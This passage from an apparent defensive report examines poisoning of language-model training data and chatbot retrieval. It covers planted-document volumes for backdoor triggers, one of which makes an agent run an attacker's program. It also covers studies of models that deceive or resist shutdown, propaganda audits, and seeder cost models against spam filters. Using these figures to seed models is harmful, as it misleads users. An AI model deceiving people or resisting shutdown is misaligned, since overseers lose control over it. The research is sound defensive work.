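A model that copied how often right and wrong solutions occurred would score 50 percent. The 86-million-parameter model scored 59 percent when errors varied randomly from problem to problem. When the right answer was compared with only one wrong answer, the same model gave the right answer a higher probability in 87 percent of comparisons. The preference looks much larger on this measure because each wrong answer has only a share of the wrong answers' total probability. With four random errors for every right solution, the right answer got about 36 percent of the probability, compared with the 20 percent that copying would give.

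The errors of people who are wrong about slug bait for different reasons may therefore partly cancel out, while those of a campaign that repeats one false claim do not. The evidence for this is mostly mathematical, though Krestnikov found a similar result on Wikipedia paragraphs when every mention of a name was changed to the same false one. But one false rule, which altered only a single step of each solution, did slightly worse than the truth, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

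Count and share probably both matter, depending on what else the corpus contains. A fixed number can be enough when few documents contradict the planted text, as with a trigger, but the seeder has to compete when many documents answer the same question differently. The company preferences may look like a case of count because few of the many texts about Boeing and Airbus say directly which is better. If Krestnikov's even split carried over to slug bait, making the false answer as likely as the true one would take about 90,000 documents in the invented corpus, 360 times the number that produced gibberish.

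### How an AI system behaves in general

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to behave badly from texts about badly behaved AI, which was the worry behind Silverbook's project. Their group, Geodesic Research, also tested his stories. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and added generated documents about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions. One model's documents showed the AI making misaligned choices, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown, while another's showed it considering such a choice and rejecting it. Each set contained more than 7 million documents, or about 1 percent of the model's training text.

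The researchers tested the models by telling them they were AI assistants and giving them 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The generated documents covered situations similar to 2,671 of these, with about 2,800 documents per scenario. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| Training data of the base model | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
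|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |

Adding 7 million documents about dangerous AI, as someone trying to make models worse might do, raised the misaligned share by 6 percentage points on familiar scenarios and had no effect on new ones. Documents about aligned AI had a far larger effect, which carried over to new scenarios. The difference may be because the web already contains so much about dangerous AI that more of it adds little. Removing discussion of AI lowered the misaligned share, which fits this explanation.

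The filter removed about 46.5 billion tokens of this discussion from the pretraining text. If they had been kept, the 5 billion tokens of generated documents in that stage would have made up roughly 10 percent of the text on the topic. The filter probably also caught many pages that mention AI without describing how it behaves, so the generated documents' share of text about AI behavior would likely have been higher.

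The benefit of the aligned documents lasted through post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them made misaligned choices in 9 percent of the matching scenarios, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary web text. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, the opposite of what a hostile seeder would want. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to remove. They trained each version only once, so chance differences between runs could account for part of these results. The scenarios were also all multiple-choice questions, which don't show what a model would do as an agent.

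The experiment doesn't show whether a few hundred documents could change a model's character. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed quantity would be enough for larger models, and the number of documents needed depends heavily on the answer. One percent of Olmo 3's first training stage would be 59 billion tokens, or about 80 million documents of the length they used. If a fixed quantity is enough, the 5.5 billion tokens they added would suffice, and fewer might, since adding the documents only late in training achieved much of the effect with a tenth of the text. Silverbook's novels total about a billion tokens, which would be less than either figure even if all of them reached the corpus.

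### Volumes tested for each goal

None of these experiments covers the easiest case for Fernway's maker, a claim about Fernway itself, so they provide no number for it.

| Goal | Volume tested | Result | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 100, 250 and 500 documents | 250 worked in every model up to 13 billion parameters; 100 failed | Whether it survives realistic post-training; whether short documents count as much as long ones |
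| Agent runs an attacker's program after a trigger | 250 to about 500,000 documents | After post-training: 0% of prompts at 250; 1.4% at 2,500 in one run; 10.5% or 92.7% at 500,000, depending on the trigger | The lowest volume that works reliably; the effect in much larger models |
| Preference for one company | 26,000 to 52 million tokens | Base models shifted 3 to 21 points; the two largest kept at most 3.3 points after post-training | The effect of varied texts instead of 40 repeated ones; whether chatbots' recommendations change |
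| False answer to an established question | 10% to 100% of the text on 52 facts | 5–9% false answers at a 10% share, 27–33% at half, over 55% at 90% | The effect within a full corpus and after post-training |
| One false rule against the true one | 50%, 60% and 80% of solutions | Even at 50%; false solution preferred in 72% and 90% of comparisons at the higher shares | Whether claims in ordinary web text compete in the same way |
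| More misaligned choices | More than 7 million documents, about 1% of tokens | From 45% to 51%, with no change on new scenarios; below the ordinary model after post-training | Whether a few hundred documents have any effect |
| Fewer misaligned choices | More than 7 million documents, about 1% of tokens | From 45% to 9%; still 9% after post-training, against 34% for the ordinary model | Whether a fixed quantity is enough as models and corpora grow |

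## Checking where position still matters

In most of the experiments on planted volume, the researchers controlled how often a model saw each planted document, which seeders on the open web can't do. A page in a developer's collection may appear in training seven times, once or never, depending largely on a quality score that works something like a search ranking. A page that never enters the corpus can still reach users through a chatbot that searches the web, but only if the chatbot selects it over other pages, so something like a ranking matters there too.

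### How often a model sees a page

When Ettinger and colleagues removed near-copies from the Olmo 3 training data, they kept the most recently crawled page from each group. If a moderator deletes a planted comment and the crawler later revisits the page, the clean version should replace the earlier one, as long as the software recognizes the two as near-copies.

Other developers could give extra weight to widely copied documents, which research cited by Ettinger and colleagues found to be of somewhat higher quality. That would reward the Pravda network for posting the same article on dozens of sites. The Olmo 3 team ignored the number of copies and repeated only pages with high quality scores.

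A small classifier gives each page its score by comparing the wording with sample texts. The team ranked the pages within each topic by score, discarded the bottom 40 percent and set the number of appearances for the rest with a curve:

appearances = C × (x − 0.4)^p × e^(λ(x − 0.4))

Here x is the page's rank within its topic, from 0 for the worst page to 1 for the best. The team chose C, p and λ separately for each topic so that the curve's average matched the amount of text they wanted from the topic and no group of pages appeared more than seven times on average.

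If a developer wants as much text from a topic as the topic contains, the average is 1. In the simple case where p = 2 and λ = 0, C is then about 13.9. A page can also appear in the late stage of training. For that stage, the team took 18.3 million of the 965 million pages that ranked in the top tenth, so each of those pages had a 1.9 percent chance of being included.

| Page's rank within its topic | Expected appearances in the first stage | Expected appearances in the late stage | Total |
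|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50th to 55th percentile | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 70th to 75th percentile | 1.47 | 0 | 1.47 |
| Top 5% | 4.59 | 0.02 | 4.61 |

A top page would appear in training about 21 times as often as a middling one, which has roughly a one-in-five chance of appearing at all. If a backdoor required 250 appearances, a seeder would need about 54 pages in the top group or 1,140 in the middle one. But 54 pages shown repeatedly may have less effect than 250 different pages. Ettinger and colleagues cite research showing that the benefit of repeating a document falls off quickly after the first handful of times.

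For most topics, the real counts would be lower. The Olmo 3 team drew 4.51 trillion tokens of web text from a pool of 8.14 trillion, so each token was used 0.55 times on average rather than once, and the team favored science and software over other subjects. At that average, a top page would appear about 2.5 times under the same curve. Training of the 32-billion-parameter model also stopped about 7 percent short of the end of the first stage.

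Position still matters much less in this ranking than in Google's. By the click shares that Moore and colleagues used, the first Google result gets at least 780 times as many visits as the 30th. There is also far more room, since Olmo 3's 480 groups hold an average of about 20 million pages each. If the Fernway article scores well, it can enter the top group without noticeably displacing other pages.

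Developers have good reason to use such a ranking, because in tests on 1-billion-parameter models, repeating the best pages worked better than giving equal weight to the top 5, 10, 30 or 50 percent. To estimate a campaign's weight in training, a defender therefore needs the planted pages' scores as well as their number.

### Text added late in training

A document may also influence a model more if it appears near the end of training. Tice and colleagues tested this with their documents about well-behaved AI. They gave one model about 500 million tokens of these documents, only in roughly the last tenth of base-model training. Another model got the same amount, mixed equally with ordinary text, in a short extra run that made up the final 1 percent of training.

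In the base models, these late additions changed behavior more than adding documents throughout training, which took eleven times as much text. The advantage disappeared after post-training, when the model that had received documents throughout made misaligned choices in 13.2 percent of cases, compared with 15.2 percent for the one that received them in the final 1 percent. Tice and colleagues conclude that late additions capture most of the benefit.

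Timing also mattered for documents about misaligned AI. When they were spread throughout training, the post-trained model behaved better than the ordinary one, but some of the late additions made the model worse even after post-training. A hostile seeder's documents could therefore do more damage if the developer happened to select them for the last stage.

The experiment doesn't fully separate timing from concentration. The added documents made up about 1 percent of the text in the last tenth of training but half of the text in the extra run. A short burst of one kind of text might have a large effect because it is so concentrated.

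A seeder would struggle to reproduce either condition. The web pages that Olmo 3's developers drew from the top tenth for the late stage averaged about 1,220 tokens, so 500 million tokens would take about 410,000 pages. Each page in the top tenth had a 1.9 percent chance of being drawn, so a seeder would need about 22 million pages there to get that many included. The Pravda network's 15 million known articles would be too few, even if all of them were distinct, in English and high-scoring.

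Pages on certain websites had a much better chance of inclusion. The Olmo 3 team also ran its own crawler, starting from handmade lists of sites it considered valuable. It kept the top 2.83 percent of pages by quality score and used nearly all of that text, 4.99 of 5.21 billion tokens, in the late stage. A planted page on one of these sites would almost certainly have gotten in if it scored high enough. Drug spammers gained a similar advantage by breaking into university websites that already ranked well.

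### Competing for a chatbot's attention

Retrieval is a chatbot's fetching of web pages at the moment it answers, as opposed to recall from training. The chatbot typically sends one or more queries to a search engine, selects a few results and adds their text to the model's input. The model can then repeat a claim that it never saw in training. The effect of a planted page depends on two probabilities:

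share of answers affected = P(chatbot fetches the page) × P(answer repeats the claim, if fetched)

When a chatbot searches the web to answer a question, the seeder faces much the same problem as the spammer. If the chatbot fetches other pages instead, the planted page has no effect on the answer, no matter how many crawls have captured it. The seeder also gets quick feedback, as the spammer does. Fernway's maker can publish an article on Monday and ask a few chatbots about the bait on Friday.

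As in training, the difficulty depends on the question. The Fernway article competes with many others if a dog owner asks about slug bait in general, but perhaps with none if the owner asks about Fernway by name. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* points out that the term "data void" comes from research on search engines, where a shortage of good pages likewise lets bad ones reach the top.

Companies already pay for help with this contest, known in the trade as generative engine optimization. A researcher at the British think tank Demos says its methods include writing pages specifically for language models and editing existing content on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, quotes another researcher's warning that states could adopt the same techniques.

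Marketers in this business often say that the pages chatbots cite tend to rank high on Google. That pattern is weak evidence that raising a page's rank will get it cited. A well-known, clearly written page may do well in both places for the same reasons, and the marketers choose the queries and sell the service. The pattern also doesn't show how likely a high-ranking page is to be cited. If a chatbot cites three pages, all from Google's top ten, then 100 percent of the cited pages rank in the top ten, but only 30 percent of the top ten were cited.

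### Two audits of the Pravda network

The claim that chatbots repeat Pravda's narratives in a third of their answers comes from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and tested ten chatbots on each claim with three types of prompt. These were a neutral question about the claim, a question worded as if the claim were true, and an attempt to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards.

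Of the 450 answers, 33.55 percent repeated the false claim, 48.22 percent debunked it and 18.22 percent did neither. Fifty-six answers, or 12 percent, linked to Pravda articles containing false claims.

NewsGuard didn't publish separate results for the three kinds of prompt, which makes the headline figure hard to interpret. The figure works out to 151 failed answers, and 150 of the prompts were attempts to produce misinformation, so those prompts could in principle account for nearly all the failures. But NewsGuard's examples show that chatbots also failed on milder prompts. When it asked neutrally whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, four chatbots repeated the staged story as fact. When it asked why Ukraine's president had banned Trump's social network, which he hadn't, six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise.

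The academic audit in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* took place in April 2025, the month after NewsGuard published its results. Its researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four instances of each in Manchester and four in Bern. They asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three were about well-known claims that major media had debunked, and five were about details found only in Pravda stories.

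Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported the false claim and 34 (8 percent) linked to Pravda sites. Several differences between the audits could explain the gap:

- **Wording.** The academic researchers asked whether the president had banned the network, while NewsGuard's example asked why he had.
- **Scoring.** NewsGuard counted a repeated claim as misinformation even when the chatbot urged caution. The academic researchers counted only answers that confirmed the claim.
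- **Chatbots.** NewsGuard tested six products that the academic researchers didn't.
- **Timing.** NewsGuard's report had already refuted some of the claims by April, so the chatbots may have had a good source to fetch.

The academic researchers also accuse NewsGuard of grouping claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard's published scoring rules don't fully support that criticism, since they class an answer that calls the claim misinformation as a debunk. Checking individual answers would be a better way to settle the dispute, but NewsGuard published only a few. Neither audit covers many claims. The academic one has 32 answers to each question, which is good evidence of how consistent chatbots are but weak evidence about claims outside its list.

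The pattern of links is more informative than the overall rates. None of the 96 answers about well-known claims linked to Pravda, compared with 14 of 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 of 160 about the obscure details. Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 links and Grok-2 the other six, while ChatGPT and Gemini supplied none. Evidently, one chatbot can link to a page that another leaves out when answering the same question.

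Even when a chatbot cited Pravda, it usually didn't endorse the claim. Only four of the 34 answers did. Using citations as a stand-in for fetched pages, the formula gives 34/416 × 4/34, or about 1 percent of answers. (Among the other 30, only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports".)

The researchers attribute the Pravda links to data voids rather than deliberate manipulation. They argue that successful manipulation would have produced such links on all kinds of questions, and that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure stories instead of copying everything. Their results show that the network does best where it has little competition. The results don't rule out manipulation, because propagandists can create data voids themselves, and the researchers acknowledge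 that somebody could target such gaps.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, distinguishes false stories that spread until they appear in search results from deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems. That distinction helps in judging the operators' motives, but the quality of the competing pages is a better guide to whether a planted page will reach users.

### Later audits

Demos tested five newer models in a study that Nilsson-Julien reported in July 2026. Its researchers wrote prompts in English, French and German based on 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organization under EU and US sanctions. All five models cited the foundation favorably at least once. In 16.6 percent of answers, the model endorsed the foundation's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated its reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Another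 30.9 percent discussed the topic without mentioning the sanctions, and 52 percent rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

The tested models weren't necessarily the products most people use. OpenAI said it had since retired its model, which had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral distinguished the raw model in the study from its ready-made agent. These objections limit what the audit shows about consumer chatbots, but other companies build products on models that developers can access.

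The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) tested 300 queries in five languages and found Russian state-attributed content in 18 percent of responses. Such sources appeared in responses to almost a quarter of the queries designed to elicit pro-Russian views, compared with just over 10 percent of neutral ones. This difference suggests that prompt wording may explain part of the gap between NewsGuard's results and the academic ones.

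| Audit | Material tested | Outcome counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, ten chatbots | Claim repeated, even with a caution | 33.55% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 13 questions, four chatbots | Claim confirmed | 5% |
| ISD | 300 queries in five languages | Russian state-attributed content appeared | 18% |
| Demos, as reported by Nilsson-Julien | 50 claims from one outlet, five models | Claim endorsed, repeated uncritically or treated as legitimate | 16.6% |

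These rates don't show a trend over time, because each audit counted something different. They also don't measure the share of ordinary conversations that contain propaganda. The auditors chose most of their questions because they expected problematic answers, and few users ask about topics such as biological laboratories in Armenia.

### Telling retrieval from training

Reports on the Pravda network often confuse the two routes. Meduza wrote that the network's articles had entered the chatbots' training data. NewsGuard had said that the network was infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve, but it also explained the danger partly in terms of training. An investigator can tell the two routes apart in three ways.

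Dates can sometimes show whether a chatbot learned a story in training or fetched it from the web. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit cited a Pravda article dated February 20, 2025, and the audit appeared the next month. A developer could hardly have trained and released a model on that article in time, so the chatbot must have fetched it. A model can't have learned a story in pretraining if the story first appeared after the model's training data ends. If the story is older, the chatbot could have either learned it or fetched it.

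Citations help too, but an investigator has to open the cited page and check that it exists and contains the claim. NewsGuard found chatbots that debunked a story and still listed Pravda articles among their sources, so a link doesn't prove that the page shaped the answer. A missing link also proves little. In the academic audit, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, yet never linked to Pravda. It may have learned the claims in training, found them on other sites or guessed "yes".

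The most direct test is to ask the same questions with retrieval switched on and off, if the product allows it. The tester should also ask about something no web page mentions, because a model may agree with a false claim just because the question suggests it. In this invented example, the tester asks each question 200 times in each setting and counts how often the chatbot says the bait is harmless to dogs.

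| Question about | Retrieval on | Retrieval off |
|---|---|---|
| Fernway | 60 | 8 |
| A bait whose name the tester has just made up | 7 | 6 |

With retrieval off, the chatbot gives only two more false answers about Fernway than about the made-up bait. That difference could be chance, so the test gives no good evidence that the model learned the claim in training. Turning retrieval on adds 52 false answers about Fernway but only one about the made-up bait, so the fetched pages explain nearly all of the problem.

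If the chatbot instead gave 60 false answers about Fernway with retrieval off and eight with it on, the model would probably have learned the claim in training, and the fetched pages would be correcting it. An audit with retrieval on could then miss a successful seeding campaign. Neither NewsGuard nor the academic researchers report a comparison with retrieval off, so their rates can't show how much any model learned from the Pravda network in training.

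## Testing search defenses that work through ranking and profit

A search company can leave a spam page at position 300, where it earns almost nothing, and wait for the owner to run out of money. Someone seeding training data may need neither a high rank nor income, so a defense that works by denying them may not stop the seeding.

### Demoting suspect pages

In 2019, Google found more than 25 billion spammy pages a day. Its systems automatically recognized most of them and kept them from ranking well, according to Google's *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important*.

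A search engine can build demotion into the ranking formula itself. Becchetti, Castillo and colleagues, in *Web Spam Detection*, describe a version of PageRank that does this. Ordinary PageRank adds up the support a page receives through chains of links and gives less weight to longer chains. A page promoted by a link farm tends to get most of its support from pages very close to it. Truncated PageRank ignores that nearby support:

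weight of support from t links away = 0 if t ≤ T, and C × α^t if t > T

Here T is the cutoff distance, α is a number below 1 that makes distant support count less, and C rescales the result. Suppose Fernway's site has a PageRank of 10, 9 of which comes from pages at most two links away, and a veterinary clinic's site has a PageRank of 8, 3 of which comes from pages that close. Fernway ranks higher under PageRank. Setting T to 2 removes the support from those nearby pages, leaving Fernway with 1 and the clinic with 5 before rescaling, so the clinic moves ahead.

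Becchetti and colleagues used 18.5 million British web pages from 2002 to test a classifier that combined Truncated PageRank with other link measures. It identified 77 to 78 percent of spam hosts and wrongly flagged about 2 percent of normal ones.

Demotion works because other pages move up to take the suspect page's place and users rarely look far down the list. No user scrolls through a training corpus, so the closest equivalent is to show the model a suspect page less often. Under the simplified Olmo 3 curve, suppose planted pages were demoted from the top 5 percent of their topic to just above the middle. A seeder who needs 250 appearances would then have to place 1,140 pages instead of 54, which is still a small campaign.

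Demotion works better against a seeder who needs a large share of a topic. If 90,000 planted pages compete with 90,000 others about slug bait, cutting the planted pages' weight to a twentieth reduces their share from 50 percent to about 5 percent. But if nobody else has written about a subject, the planted pages keep 100 percent of it at any weight above zero. Only a weight of zero, which amounts to deleting the page, is sure to work.

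Search companies' rules may also not cover seeders. Google prohibits "scaled content abuse", which *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026) defines as producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings. Someone who publishes 10,000 pages purely for training crawlers has a different purpose. Google may still rank those pages low because they are poor, but a developer who copied the rule would need to define the abuse without mentioning rankings.

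Developers have one advantage over search engines, because a publisher whose pages they leave out of a corpus loses no visible position and may never find out. A website's owner can see a demotion in search and complain about it. The European Union objected to Google's policy against publishing outside companies' pages on a reputable site to exploit its ranking, because the policy also demoted news publishers. Since August 30, 2026, manual demotions under that policy no longer apply to users in the European Economic Area, according to a report carried by Euronext.

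### Limiting results per site

Newcomb (2019) reported in *Google Is Changing Its Search Results. Here's What to Expect* that Google would stop showing more than two pages from the same site in its top results. Google still describes this as its general practice, with exceptions when more pages from one site are especially relevant. It usually counts subdomains as part of the main site, so splitting a site into subdomains usually won't get around the limit.

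By the click shares that Moore and colleagues used, a site holding the entire first page would get 98.9 percent of the clicks, while a site limited to the top two places would get 60 percent. Under that limit, a spammer would need at least five sites that rank well to fill all ten places.

Limiting each domain to two results does searchers little harm, because a page with ten places has to leave out nearly everything anyway. The same limit would remove almost all of a corpus. Common Crawl's August 2026 release contains 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million domains, an average of about 65 each. Keeping two pages per domain would leave at most 66 million, or 3 percent of the crawl.

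A developer could set a much looser limit, such as 1,000 documents per domain. That would reduce the 15 million articles from the 88 Pravda websites in CheckFirst's dataset to at most 88,000, a severe loss for a campaign that depends on supplying a large share of the documents on a topic. But 250 documents were enough to make Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish, and a seeder could put that many on one site without exceeding the limit.

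The limit also does nothing against planted comments, which can be spread across thousands of other people's sites. And it would affect Wikipedia and other large reference sites most. A developer would probably exempt those, but many of them let strangers contribute text.

Common Crawl already limits how many pages it takes from each domain, although the limit depends on how well connected the domain is. Any further limit in the curation pipeline would mainly affect campaigns that publish huge numbers of pages on a few sites.

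### Crowding out spam with better pages

If ten good pages about slug bait outrank the Fernway article, it falls to the second page and loses nearly all its visitors. This can happen without Google recognizing the article as spam or knowing that it is false. Google's guide describes systems that favor authoritative pages and rank original reporting above pages that merely cite it.

Ranking defenses work poorly when good pages are scarce. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina explain that only a couple of pages may be relevant to a query with a rare word, so even a spam page with low scores can appear near the top. As a partial remedy, Google shows searchers a warning when its systems lack confidence in the overall quality of the results.

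A corpus has no fixed number of places, so good articles can't push planted ones out and can only dilute them. In the earlier example, Fernway's maker got 20 articles into a corpus that held five others about the product. Adding ten independent articles would reduce the maker's share of the topic from 80 percent to 57, and reducing it to 10 percent would take a total of 175. In a search, ten good pages could be enough to clear the maker's articles off a first page of ten results.

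The developer can also dilute planted text by upsampling. Showing the model each of the five independent articles seven times would reduce the maker's share to 36 percent, if repeated articles counted as much as new ones. But it is difficult to know which five to repeat, because a classifier that scores pages by their wording may rate a well-written false article as highly as a true one.

Dilution protects a model's answers to questions that many people have already written about, without any effort from the developer. It protects little against a backdoor, because hardly any other document contains the trigger. In the fine-tuning experiments by Clarke and colleagues, adding clean examples even strengthened the planted behavior.

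### Leaving junk that nobody sees

Google keeps a lot of junk out of its index. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) quotes an affidavit by Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, saying that only a fraction of the pages Google crawls enter the index. Montti notes in Search Engine Journal that SpamBrain, Google's AI spam detector, blocks some pages before they are indexed. But indexed pages have spam scores too, so some suspicious pages presumably get through.

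Search companies can tolerate these pages because they mainly cost money. In *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006) inspected 17,168 English-language pages from Microsoft's MSN Search crawl and judged 13.8 percent of them to be spam. They calculated that an engine that couldn't distinguish spam from other pages would waste about a seventh of its resources.

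A language model trains on every page in its corpus, including pages no person has read. Many of the junk pages probably do no harm. One page from a tarpit reached the released FineWeb corpus, and nothing suggests that it changed any model. Krestnikov's experiments suggest that random errors partly cancel out. Planted documents are more dangerous because they all push the model in the same direction.

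A search company that tolerates too much junk will eventually see it in the results, but a developer who looks only at ordinary test scores could release a poisoned model without knowing it. Hu and colleagues gave their 4-billion-parameter models general ability tests after pretraining. The poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent and the clean one 58.3 percent, so the scores did not reveal the backdoor.

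Several other search defenses depend on someone seeing the page, or on the search engine being able to change its results later. Google feeds clicks and hovers into its ranking models, but nobody clicks on a training document. Google's human reviewers look for spam that its software missed, but reviewers who read 10,000 random pages from Olmo 3's 3.15 billion web documents would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing any of 250 planted ones. Google's *August 2026 spam update* (2026) took less than three days to roll out, but a developer can't demote a document once a model has been trained on it.

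All of these defenses remain useful when a chatbot fetches pages from a search engine. Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search results. However, Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, points to a Cornell Tech paper on why this is difficult to enforce at the source. Demotion can stop propagandists who target these answers because they still need a high ranking, but cutting their profits can't, since they don't need to earn anything from it.

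### When imperfect detection is enough

Search defenders have long argued that they can win without catching all spam. Ntoulas and colleagues concluded that victory "does not require perfection", only enough detection to change the economics for a would-be spammer.

Their detector's best single clue was how much a page's text could be compressed, since repetitive text compresses well. Used alone, it caught 27.9 percent of the spam. A classifier that combined it with many other clues caught 86.2 percent and wrongly flagged 199 of 14,804 genuine pages, or 1.3 percent. At an 86.2 percent detection rate (the fraction of spam pages or planted documents that a defense catches), a spammer has to make about seven pages for every one that survives. Ntoulas and colleagues hoped further research would make effective spam more expensive than genuine content.

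Whether spam pays depends on the detection rate d, the cost c of making a page and the income R from each page that escapes detection. A spammer who makes N pages earns

profit = N × ((1 − d) × R − c)

Spam therefore pays only if (1 − d)R > c. Suppose a page costs 10 cents and an undetected page earns $2 on average. With 90 percent detection, 1,000 pages cost $100, and the 100 survivors earn $200. With 96 percent detection, the 40 survivors earn only $80, and the spammer loses $20. With a million pages, the loss would be $20,000. The break-even point is 95 percent detection, however many pages the spammer makes. If demotion halves the average income to $1, the break-even point falls to 90 percent, so the defender can detect a smaller share of pages and still make spam unprofitable.

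Seeders who don't depend on income face a different calculation. They need n surviving documents and can make up for losses by publishing more:

cost = n × c / (1 − d)

They have to stop only when this exceeds their budget. The table assumes each document costs 10 cents. Based on Silverbook's estimate for novels, generating a 1,000-word page costs about 2 cents, and the other 8 cents allow for publishing it. The true cost could be much higher or lower, but every cost in the table would change in proportion.

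| Detection rate | Documents published for 250 survivors | Cost | Documents published for 1,000,000 survivors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 250 | $25 | 1 million | $100,000 |
| 90% | 2,500 | $250 | 10 million | $1 million |
| 99% | 25,000 | $2,500 | 100 million | $10 million |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | $25,000 | 1 billion | $100 million |

If a filter detects 99 percent of seeded documents, a seeder who needs 250 to survive must produce 25,000, which costs only $2,500, half of Silverbook's grant. At 99.9 percent, the seeder must produce 250,000, and the $25,000 cost might stop a hobbyist but not a company or a government. The American Sunlight Project estimated that the Pravda network published about 10,000 articles a day. At that rate, it could produce 25,000 documents in less than three days and 250,000 in less than four weeks.

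Some of the larger goals could realistically require a million surviving documents. Hu and colleagues used up to about 500,000 documents, and Tice and colleagues used more than 7 million. At 90 percent detection, a government could still afford the $1 million cost. At 99 percent, the seeder has to publish 100 million documents, which would take the Pravda network about 27 years at that pace. Deterrence then works much as it does in search, because the seeder runs out of money or time.

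Cheaper text weakens deterrence. If the cost per document falls to a tenth, the defender has to raise detection from 99 to 99.9 percent to keep the seeder's cost the same for each document that gets through. Making documents ten times as expensive to publish has the opposite effect.

A seeder can also run out of places to publish before running out of money. Graf and colleagues estimate that a seeder would have to comment on about 6,300 open pages to get 250 documents into the corpus, even without any special detection. A new check that caught 99.9 percent of the planted documents would raise this to 6.3 million pages, out of the roughly 16 million such pages in a crawl the size of August 2026's. Getting a million documents into the corpus this way would be impossible even without a new check, because commenting on all 16 million pages would yield only about 630,000.

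All these figures assume that each document has the same, independent chance of detection. Under that assumption, a seeder would need to publish only about 11 percent more documents than the table shows to have a 95 percent chance of at least 250 surviving.

In practice, detections are probably correlated. If a defender finds one planted page and removes the whole network it belongs to, publishing more pages on that network won't help the seeder. But correlation can also favor the seeder, because a filter that misses one document will probably miss others like it. A defense that catches 99 percent of planted documents on average might catch almost none from a particular campaign.

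Detection rates also tend to fall once attackers can study the defense. In her affidavit, Reid wrote that "fighting spam depends on obscurity" and warned that leaked spam scores would show spammers which legitimate websites Google considered low-risk, so they could buy or hack them. A developer who releases a quality classifier gives up some obscurity, so a detection rate measured before the release may overstate how well the classifier works afterward.

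### Counting visits and counting documents

Google's published success rates can't supply a value for d in these formulas. Google (2023) reported that more than 99 percent of visits from its search engine were free of spam. It had published almost the same figure for years, but it hadn't always measured the same thing. Google's *This year in Search Spam* (2019) reported that well under 1 percent of the results users visited were spam, while Google (2022) described more than 99 percent of searches as spam-free. A search that shows a spam result nobody clicks adds no spam visit, but it may still count as a search with spam.

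The visit figure makes sense for a search company because it gives most weight to the pages that most people see, so spam that nobody sees barely affects it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Webspam Report 2020* (2021) quotes Google as saying that very little spam reaches "the top results anyone sees".

Suppose a search returns 100 results, with ten genuine pages first and 90 spam pages after them. By the click shares above, 98.9 percent of visits would go to genuine pages. A developer who collected all 100 pages for training would get a corpus that was 90 percent spam. The two measures are:

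share of visits free of spam = visits to genuine pages / all visits

detection rate = planted documents caught / all planted documents

Google also reports that SpamBrain found five times as many spam sites in 2022 as in 2021. A later post, *How we're using AI to combat the latest scams* (Bawa and Parakh), reports that Google blocks hundreds of millions of scam results a day and catches 20 times as many scam pages as before. These counts show that Google is catching more, but they don't measure the share it misses. If the number of spam sites grew tenfold while the number detected grew fivefold, the detection rate would have halved.

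Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. A filter that called every page genuine would catch no spam, yet it would have correctly labeled 86.2 percent of the pages that Ntoulas and colleagues judged. In a corpus of 3.15 billion documents with 250 planted ones, the same filter would be more than 99.99999 percent accurate.

A developer can't calculate the detection rate from the real web, because nobody knows how many planted documents got through. The developer can instead run known test documents through a copy of the pipeline, as Graf and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did. Even if the filter catches every test document, the developer needs about 300 independent ones to be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 99 percent of planted documents, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it catches at least 99.9 percent. The test documents also have to resemble what a seeder would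 publish.

Even a removal rate of 99.9 percent isn't enough for the developer to judge whether a corpus is safe. If a seeder publishes a million documents, 1,000 will survive on average, four times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish.

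## Adapting search defenses that act before ranking

Search companies also judge pages and websites before anyone types a query. They estimate which sites to trust, which pages are copies and which belong to a spam network. A model developer can use similar judgments to decide which pages to crawl, which to keep and how often to show them to the model. But a search company can use an uncertain judgment in its ranking, where a mistake moves a page up or down the results, whereas a developer who makes a mistake either trains on a planted document or throws away good text.

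### Trust that spreads along links

TrustRank starts with a few websites that a person has checked and spreads trust from them along links, on the assumption that good sites seldom link to bad ones. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, compute it with a variant of PageRank:

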